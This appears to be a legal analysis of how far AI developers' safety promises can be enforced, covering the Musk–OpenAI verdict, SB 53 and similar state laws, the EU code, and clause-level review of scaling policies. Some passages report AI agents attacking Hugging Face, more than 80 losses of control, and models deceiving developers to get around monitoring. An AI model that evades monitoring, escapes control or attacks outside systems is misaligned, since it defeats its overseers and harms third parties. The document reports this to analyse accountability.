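After a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims, including the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust. She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss "on the spot" (Goldman (2026), *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

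Musk had three years to sue over the trust and two to sue for unjust enrichment, counted from when he discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged wrong. He said he had not understood its extent until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. But he testified that in 2017 he began to suspect he was "being swindled," and in September 2020 he wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

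The jury could reach this result without deciding whether OpenAI had made Musk a binding promise or broken one. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, as The Decoder (2026) reported. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, nevertheless told reporters that they had found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts". Musk overstated the result in the other direction, writing that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. Savitt was right that lateness is a real defense rather than a technicality, since memories fade and investors commit money assuming that old disputes are over. But the verdict is not a precedent for treating a company's founding promises as unenforceable.

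Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. That court does not appear to have ruled since. The appeal would be hard to win because appeals courts rarely overturn findings about what someone knew and when. A win would probably lead to further proceedings on the founding promises, not a finding that OpenAI broke them.

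The time limits could also bar claims by people who relied on a scaling policy. Companies usually loosen these policies in steps, as Anthropic did with its escape clause. For someone who objects only to the last step, the time to sue may have started with an earlier one.

### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI made much more enforceable promises in October 2025, when it wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have sued to stop the restructuring. This gave them bargaining power that readers of a website lack.

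The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has most of what a published policy is missing. Each side gave something up, a San Francisco court has authority over disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI made several undertakings about safety:

- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
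- The committee's chair cannot sit on the for-profit company's board, but can attend its meetings and receive its safety information.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The attorney general gets advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission or control.
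- Senior company officials will be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

California can also hire experts to review a proposed change and charge the nonprofit for their reasonable costs. The state's decision not to object depended on OpenAI having supplied accurate information and left out nothing material. If OpenAI had hidden a serious safety problem during the review, the state could argue that it no longer had to keep its side of the deal.

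Delaware obtained similar commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". She can therefore sue on the public's behalf, but members of the public can't make her do so. California's attorney general had already declined to join Musk's case.

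These terms govern who makes safety decisions more than what those decisions must be. The committee may stop a dangerous release but has no stated duty to do so. A promise to keep taking measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others sets no minimum for those measures. The right to notice would give the state time to seek a court order but does not give it a veto. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board could decide to give up.

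Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). His criticism is a good reason to watch what the committee does, but the agreement is a clear improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain, that plan would have made the company an ordinary public benefit corporation and given the separate nonprofit no explicit role in AI safety.

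Other developers may never face such a negotiation, because the two states had leverage only through OpenAI's start as a charity. Anthropic, for example, has been a for-profit company from the start.

### What a public benefit purpose adds

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

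This purpose mostly protects directors who want to be cautious. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge ruled against Craigslist's founders, who had argued that they could defend the site's community-minded culture against a minority shareholder without aiming to increase the company's value. Directors of a public benefit corporation have a much better answer to a shareholder who complains that delaying a model cost money.

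The purpose is far less useful for forcing reluctant directors to be careful, because only shareholders who hold at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. For a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, that is about 24,100 shares. OpenAI has no listed shares, so at the $852 billion valuation that The Next Web mentioned in May 2026, an investor would need a stake of about $17 billion. The nonprofit and Microsoft each own roughly a quarter of the company and easily qualify, but few others could.

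Even a shareholder large enough to sue would probably lose. Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. A court would very likely uphold a decision by Anthropic's directors to release a model despite a worrying safety report if they had read the report and reasoned that less careful rivals would otherwise dominate the market. Owning shares would not by itself give the directors a conflict. If the shareholder won, the likely remedy would be a court order, since companies can usually shield directors from damages for this kind of failure.

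OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety because its certificate requires them to consider only the mission, rather than balance it against other interests. But most people who might be harmed by a bad decision still couldn't sue over it. Under Delaware's statute, directors owe no duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, even when the intended beneficiary is all of humanity.

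## Laws that require a company to follow its own safety policy

The public usually cannot use contract or charity law to enforce a developer's safety promises, because the developer owes them to someone else or to nobody. Some states have responded by making developers answer to the state for their safety policies. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a developer to publish its own safety policy, follow it and describe it truthfully. The law lets the developer decide in that policy which tests it must run and when it must hold back a model.

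A company can violate SB 53 by breaking a promise in its safety policy, even if it made the promise sincerely and nobody relied on it. The FTC's privacy cases had a similar effect, but mostly on companies that had chosen to publish a policy, whereas SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety policy.

The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with findings that the major developers had already made safety policies an industry best practice, but that "not all developers" reported consistently enough to protect the public. The law leaves the details of these policies to the companies, which keeps it from going out of date whenever someone invents a better test, but also lets the companies set the standard by which the state judges them.

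### What SB 53 requires

The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Their policies, which the law calls frontier AI frameworks, must address catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition does not cover a promise about teenagers' mental health.

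A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, protection against theft and the risks of using its models internally. But the law sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a developer could probably satisfy the outside assessment requirement by explaining that it rarely uses outside assessors.

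Suppose a developer's framework states that an outside laboratory will test every new model for biological risks before release, and the developer then releases a model without that test. The attorney general would need to show only that the framework promised the test and that the test did not happen. Good intentions would not be a defense, though they might reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

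The developer could try to avoid the violation by changing its framework first. SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law doesn't require the justification to be a good one. Read literally, the 30-day rule would let the developer drop the outside test on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the new framework and justification on 30 March. The state could argue that the company must follow the published version until it publishes a replacement. That seems the more sensible reading, but the text doesn't settle the question.

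SB 53 also bans all frontier developers, regardless of revenue, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks. Unlike securities and consumer law, the ban applies even when the audience isn't buying anything, so it easily covers a false claim about protecting unreleased models from foreign spies.

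The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who honestly repeats a claim should be safe if her staff checked it carefully, but might not be if she never asked whether anybody had checked it. The ban is therefore stricter than securities fraud law, which requires scienter, but more forgiving than Section 11. The exception applies only to statements, so it would not excuse the missing laboratory test.

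A less conspicuous provision, which may matter more in practice, requires a large developer to publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside involvement, and the other steps it took to fulfill its framework. The developer must therefore turn its general promise to test into a factual claim about a particular model, which a court can check. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

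### Penalties and who can enforce

Only the attorney general can collect civil penalties under SB 53. The penalties apply only to large developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. The total could be higher if a judge counted each untested model or false statement as a separate violation, but the law doesn't specify how to count violations.

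SB 53's penalty section does not mention court orders, but the statute leaves other legal remedies intact. California's Unfair Competition Law allows courts to stop "unlawful" business practices, and the attorney general could presumably sue under it over a breach of SB 53. Private plaintiffs who had lost money might try the same thing, since the California Supreme Court held in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) that private plaintiffs could sue under the Unfair Competition Law over violations of a banking statute that gave them no right to sue.

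The state also needs to find out about violations, and most of the evidence is inside the company. SB 53 protects employees who report a suspected violation to the attorney general, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those responsibilities who noticed that the company had not run a promised test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

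### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of its RAISE Act, which prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An amendment replaced that version with one close to SB 53. The governor signed it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so that a first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million and each later one at most $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains. Illinois adopted a third law of this kind, SB 315, in July 2026.

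| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same subjects | How it "approaches" the same subjects |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
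| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

New York's "in detail" wording may prove important, because a framework that promised only "appropriate testing" might barely satisfy California's law but would be hard to defend as a detailed description. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write rules and may require further reporting. Developers usually publish one framework for all their customers, so a strict New York rule about detail could also improve the frameworks that Californians read.

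Of these states, only Illinois requires an outsider to check compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the use of third parties in California and New York a "self-described policy commitment". The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text of the bill gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted documents. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

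The engrossed text also delays the duty to follow a framework until 2028, so the first audits would cover a new obligation. The auditor reports on whether the company substantially complied, not on whether its framework was good, so a developer that promised very little and kept those promises could receive a clean report.

### What signing the EU code changes

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk, regardless of their own safety policies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

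A signatory to that chapter agrees to write a safety framework that sets criteria in advance for acceptable risk, and to proceed with a model only if its risks meet them. It must give the framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public may get only a summary.

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act's duty to manage systemic risk also applies to Meta, which didn't sign. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information. Signatories get a more predictable relationship with the regulator, but they aren't immune from enforcement, because following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine.

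The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, but models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Through the AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, require safeguards and, if necessary, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. More importantly, the Commission can decide that a company followed its framework and still did too little, which no California official can do under SB 53.

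### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic keeps its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework it uses to comply with SB 53. On its *Transparency Hub*, the company says the RSP reflects what Anthropic thinks best practices should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements".

The compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The EU code lists the same four areas, so Anthropic seems to have built the framework around what regulators ask for. The RSP has a separate threshold for AI that automates research in important fields, including AI development. Anthropic's list of risks for the framework doesn't include this one, although some of the danger would fall under loss of control.

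If Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the RSP, it would argue that it had not violated SB 53. This argument is good but might fail. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The RSP fits that definition quite well, whatever Anthropic calls it. Anthropic could respond that the law requires "a" framework and that it has clearly identified which document that is. No court appears to have decided the question.

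The ban on false statements applies to the RSP in any case, because it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic says, for example, that it publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months and that independent outsiders can review them. It might be free to end this practice, but it could not falsely claim that a review had taken place. Anthropic also has an anonymous channel for employees to report breaches of the RSP, but SB 53's protection would cover such a report only if the employee reasonably believed that it revealed a violation of the law or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger.

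There is a reasonable case for keeping the RSP separate from the document the law enforces. If Anthropic could be penalized for breaking any sentence of the RSP, its lawyers would want to remove the most ambitious ones, and the company has been open about which document is enforceable. But readers may still assume that the law enforces the RSP, which is better known.

### Does the law reward thin frameworks?

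A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write fewer rules. Suppose one developer promises that an outside laboratory will test every model, while a competitor promises to "consider external testing where appropriate". If both release a model without an outside test, only the first has broken SB 53, although it may have done more testing overall.

The low penalties make this less of a problem. A company with billions of dollars in revenue is unlikely to weaken its framework just to avoid a fine capped at $1 million, but such a small fine also gives it little reason to keep an expensive promise. A finding that the company broke its own safety rules could also lead to bad publicity, a lawsuit by investors or the loss of a large customer, any of which would probably cost it more than the fine.

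Other pressures discourage thin frameworks. New York requires detail, European regulators can judge whether a framework is adequate, and anyone can compare the published versions. A developer that sells to hospitals or banks might lose business if its framework were obviously weaker than its competitors'. These pressures will probably prevent empty documents, but they are less likely to stop a company from replacing "will" with "may" in one sentence of a long framework, especially if that sentence would otherwise delay a profitable model.

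### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "ambiguous" safeguard

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a developer was accused of breaking it. OpenAI's scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, classifies models by how dangerous their capabilities are. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, OpenAI announced that it was treating a launch as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the coding model had reached that level.

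The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards for such a model and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place before release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California’s AI safety law* (2026), which reported the group's claims, these safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the safeguards were necessary only for models with both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

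The dispute shows how much can depend on who interprets a company's framework. If the company's reading always wins, the duty to comply means little, because the company can explain after the fact what it meant. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever wrote it, and there is a good argument for treating frameworks the same way, since the developer could have written its framework more clearly. But judges are often reluctant to impose penalties under unclear rules. SB 53 requires courts to interpret the law itself "liberally" but includes no rule for interpreting a company's framework.

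SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days if its clarification materially changed the framework's meaning, but nothing further if it only explained what the framework already meant. A reasonable misreading might excuse OpenAI for saying it had complied, but not for failing to comply.

The case could teach developers to be less cautious. OpenAI classified the model as High as a precaution, without proof that it belonged in that category, and this exposed the company to the allegation. A company that waited for proof would have avoided the dispute. A framework can reduce this problem by stating exactly which safeguards apply when the evidence is uncertain.

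The same safeguards came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has broken its own rules* (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether the company had properly put the safeguards in place for models it used internally on a large scale. SB 53 would cover such a failure, because a company's framework must address catastrophic risks from internal use. But the experts were outside the company, and no authority has publicly confirmed their doubts.

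### Why California used an older law

When California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026, the state's Attorney General alleged that the company had "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That is very close to SB 53's wording, but the title of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance instead. These older laws are more useful to the state because they allow court orders and do not require it to prove which of OpenAI's policies counts as its statutory framework.

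SB 53's reporting rules may also have been of little use, because a developer could lose control of its agents dozens of times and owe the state few incident reports, or none. A loss of control, such as the more than 80 that OpenAI admitted to, is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify, if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

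The attorney general complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of messages to outsiders. OpenAI may dispute that. But if the state has to fight for records in a case this prominent, it will struggle to spot less publicized breaches. No court appears to have penalized a developer under SB 53 so far. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

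### Telling regulators one thing and investors another

These laws will probably have their largest effect through the records they create. A large developer now has to describe its safety work in a framework and in a report on each new model. It must also send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that if a developer gives investors or customers a more favorable account, they can use the discrepancy against it.

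The main example is a lawsuit over Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but reporting rules required it to tell regulators what had happened. The full account became public only after California suspended Cruise's permit. In March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and let investors proceed with key claims.

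The judge also let investors sue over the claim that the cars had "Level 4" autonomy, because an engineering standard defines that term. They could not sue over "fully driverless", which reasonable people would take to mean that nobody sat behind the wheel. SB 53 could have a similar effect for AI developers because it defines terms such as "critical safety incident". If an executive tells investors that her company has had no critical safety incidents, the claim might be accurate even after 80 losses of control, but investors could call it a half-truth if she left those out.

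The new records could also help investors prove what executives knew, which was often the obstacle in the BP case. SB 53 requires large developers to share anonymous internal safety reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter, except any officer or director the report accuses. Pao and colleagues point out that a similar Connecticut law could let investors argue that executives knew their public descriptions of risk were false.

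These records will be hard to get. California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from its public records law, and discovery usually begins too late to help investors get past a motion to dismiss. Cruise's investors benefited from a regulator that acted publicly. Without similar action or a leak, people misled by an AI developer's public statements might never see its confidential reports.

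Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, advise companies to check their public statements for words such as "all" and "every", and to prefer plain, nontechnical language that nobody can measure against a legal definition. This is sensible for a company, but if developers follow the advice, their speeches and advertisements will become vaguer as their legally required documents become more precise.

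## How current scaling policies and pledges fare under these tests

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two safety documents, one that addresses legal requirements and one that makes promises beyond them. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU code. Its older scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, "remains the foundation" and includes practices that go beyond the law. The most ambitious promises are therefore mostly in the voluntary documents, and anyone who wants to enforce one needs a legal basis for enforcing that specific promise.

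### The current texts

Anthropic's RSP has reached version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The company has amended it four times since the February rewrite.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, after a new model called Astra came close to the framework's "Critical" level of hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level, and still linked to the 2025 version of the framework.

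Google DeepMind published a third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, extending its safety reviews to some models it uses only internally. The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the White House Accord of 2026 are much shorter, and each covers several companies.

### Five kinds of sentence

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had "begun working with embedded evaluators", outsiders who get access like an employee's. Because this is a claim of present fact, the safe harbor would not protect it. Anthropic's shares had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, so investors could try to sue for fraud if the claim was false and material.

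Promises to hire an auditor by 31 December or to publish a report every six months are dated undertakings, so nobody has to judge whether they apply. A conditional undertaking takes effect only if something happens, and someone has to judge whether it has. Amodei's essay contains a conditional undertaking with an unusually private condition. He believes that AI can be built safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

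*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's 10 November 2026 amendment to its IPO filing, in which the company wrote that it had met the RSP's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. This was an opinion, despite sounding like a report, because Anthropic based it on what it expected from future models.

A single project can produce several of these kinds of statement. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a system that would find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It gave a target date of 1 January 2027 and expressed "moderate confidence", which is an opinion. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it announced on 19 October that it had finished early. Missing the target would have broken no promise, but falsely claiming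 to have met it could be deceptive. Anyone testing the claim might start with its scope, because the goal covered chemical and biological weapons, while the comparison Anthropic described involved its biological weapons filters.

A date alone doesn't turn a goal into a promise. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). But the plan is part of its safety roadmap, and the company expressly declines to treat the roadmap's goals as binding.

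### Twelve clauses

Half of the clauses below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The OpenAI clause comes from *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the company's current framework, and the Google DeepMind clause comes from the February 2025 version of its framework. The last column gives the most promising legal route for each clause, though in several cases it is a poor one.

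| Clause | Source | Kind | What would show a breach | Legal route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | RSP | Dated undertaking | No new report by mid-February 2027 | SB 53, if a court treats the RSP as Anthropic's legal framework; otherwise consumer deception |
| Unredacted reports go to many employees "(at least 200)" | RSP | Dated undertaking, due with each report | Access records showing fewer recipients | SB 53, on the same condition |
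| "On approximately an annual basis, we will commission a third-party review" | RSP | Dated undertaking, loosely worded | No reviewer hired for well over a year | SB 53, on the same condition; deception if Anthropic claims a review that never happened |
| Anthropic will share a new version "prior to or on its effective date" | RSP | Dated undertaking | Internal records showing that staff applied new rules before publication | Deception of customers who relied on the old version |
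| Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | White House Accord deadlines | Dated undertaking | No signed contract on 1 January | Securities fraud or consumer deception, if a company falsely claims to have an auditor |
| If clearly ahead, Anthropic will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | RSP | Conditional undertaking | Papers showing that leaders knew the company was ahead, lacked a strong safety argument and carried on | Securities fraud or deception, if they never meant to delay |
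| "We may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Conditional undertaking | Weaker safeguards with no public acknowledgment | Consumer deception |
| Adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether other organizations adopt similar ones | Google DeepMind | Conditional undertaking | Almost nothing | Probably none |
| "Not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its risks stay above the thresholds | Seoul commitments | Conditional undertaking | A company's own assessment putting the risk above its own threshold | Deception, if the company hid the assessment |
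| Roadmap goals are "not hard commitments" | RSP | Goal | Missing a goal breaches nothing | None for the goal; several for a false progress report |
| "We completed this goal ahead of its January 1, 2027 target" | Anthropic's roadmap updates | Present fact | Test results showing that the bug bounty did better | SB 53's ban on false statements; consumer deception |
| "We have met this threshold based on what we expect from future models" | Anthropic's IPO filing | Opinion | Forecasts or messages showing that leaders thought otherwise | Section 11, if the sentence was material and stayed in the final registration statement; fraud |

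### Procedure is easier to check than safety

All five dated undertakings in the table concern procedure: reports, readers, reviewers and publication dates. Promises about how much danger a company will accept are conditional. Anthropic states this distinction when describing its roughly annual outside review, which "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It does not promise to publish the review.

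The RSP contains one fairly firm promise about safeguards themselves. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its current protections against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. These include filters "at least as robust as" its first generation of Constitutional Classifiers, which screen what users ask and what the model answers. An outside tester with access to both the old and new filters could run the same attacks against each and count how many got through. The promise does not depend on what competitors do, and Anthropic's only caveat is that it cannot guarantee the protections will always be sufficient against attackers who keep adapting.

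Other promises about safeguards are less firm than they look. The RSP uses the words "We will" to introduce a list of steps for Anthropic to take once it meets its threshold for automated research. One is to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company logs all its critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for threats. But according to a footnote, the list only summarizes commitments made elsewhere, including in the roadmap, where they are goals. A claimant could argue that ordinary readers take "we will" as a promise. Anthropic would probably win in a securities case, because judges expect investors to read the surrounding text. A consumer regulator would have a better chance, because fine print does not necessarily correct a misleading overall impression.

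The easiest clauses to check tend to matter least to customers and investors. If Anthropic gave an unredacted Risk Report to 150 employees instead of 200, access records would quickly prove the breach, but it would be unlikely to lead anyone to buy or sell shares. A late Risk Report would matter more, especially if the company was delaying bad news. Anthropic published reports in February and August 2026. The August report covered its models as of 15 July, and the RSP allows at most 30 days between that date and publication, so the report was due by 14 August. The next one is due about six months later.

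Procedural promises can still help plaintiffs prove other claims. Investors in BP lost several claims because they could not show what particular executives knew. Anthropic's chief executive receives each Risk Report along with the internal criticism of it, and the board and at least 200 employees see the final version. If a report warned of a danger that the company then publicly denied, those executives would find it hard to claim they had not known. But the amendment of 8 July reduced the number of potential witnesses, because Anthropic had previously promised the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. It said some information was now too sensitive to share so widely, which is plausible for a fast-growing company with valuable secrets.

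A company can also follow all these procedures and still release a dangerous model. The RSP requires Anthropic to explain whether it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks, but sets no level of risk at which Anthropic must conclude that they don't.

### Who decides that a trigger has been met

A conditional commitment depends heavily on who decides whether its condition has been met. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the "ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer also interprets the policy. If the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust is a group of trustees who have no financial interest in the company and can elect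 a majority of its directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). The board must also approve amendments to the policy after consulting the trust. These approvals are a real check on the chief executive, but everyone involved is part of Anthropic's own governance.

Similarly, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release, and OpenAI has promised California that the committee will keep that power. Signatories of the Seoul commitments set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, so a company could avoid breaking its commitments by setting its thresholds high.

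The dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how difficult these judgments can be. Anthropic says it will have crossed the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI's own contribution, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms would normally make training nine times more effective in a year, so a doubled pace would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective.

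Anthropic revised this definition in April and again on 8 July, when it clarified that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, which lists the changes to the policy, describes the company's position one week after the July revision. According to Zinner, Anthropic found that leading indicators pointed to a less than twofold acceleration. The nonprofit METR, which had read the private version, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the 81-times example, that would be about 76 times.

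METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. After reading METR's separate assessment of the situation in October, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment.

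Four days later Anthropic reached the same conclusion, but based it on its expectations. In an assessment dated the day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the assessment covers a single model, while the later conclusion is about the company's overall rate of progress.

The difference could still affect Anthropic's obligations. The company must get a full outside review whenever a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, which the RSP defines as one that "we conclude" crosses the threshold. Anthropic could therefore argue that the rule does not apply because it has met the threshold but has no highly capable model yet. The difference may not matter much in practice, since Anthropic has asked METR for reviews anyway and the trust can demand one. But it would give the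 company a reasonable defense if it skipped a review.

Proving in court that the true factor was 2.01 would not be enough to show that Anthropic had broken its promise. The condition is the company's own conclusion, so a claimant would need evidence that its leaders had privately concluded otherwise or had avoided looking. Outsiders can see little of the relevant evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also told investors on 2 November that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened, so a promise that depends on the company noticing acceleration may take effect late even if everyone is honest.

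Companies sometimes make safety decisions against their commercial interests. OpenAI put Astra in its most dangerous category for hacking, which requires safeguards while a model is in development. Constantin reported that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs. On 30 November, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In February, the company had withdrawn its earlier promise to pause. The RSP lets it pause whenever it likes, and lets it resume unless one of the conditions about competitors applies.

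### How one careless rival can loosen three policies

Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only if it is clearly ahead, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither condition would hold if even one competitor had such a model without strong safeguards. Anthropic also warns that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether a condition applies, since it would need to know much about its rivals' unreleased models and private safety work.

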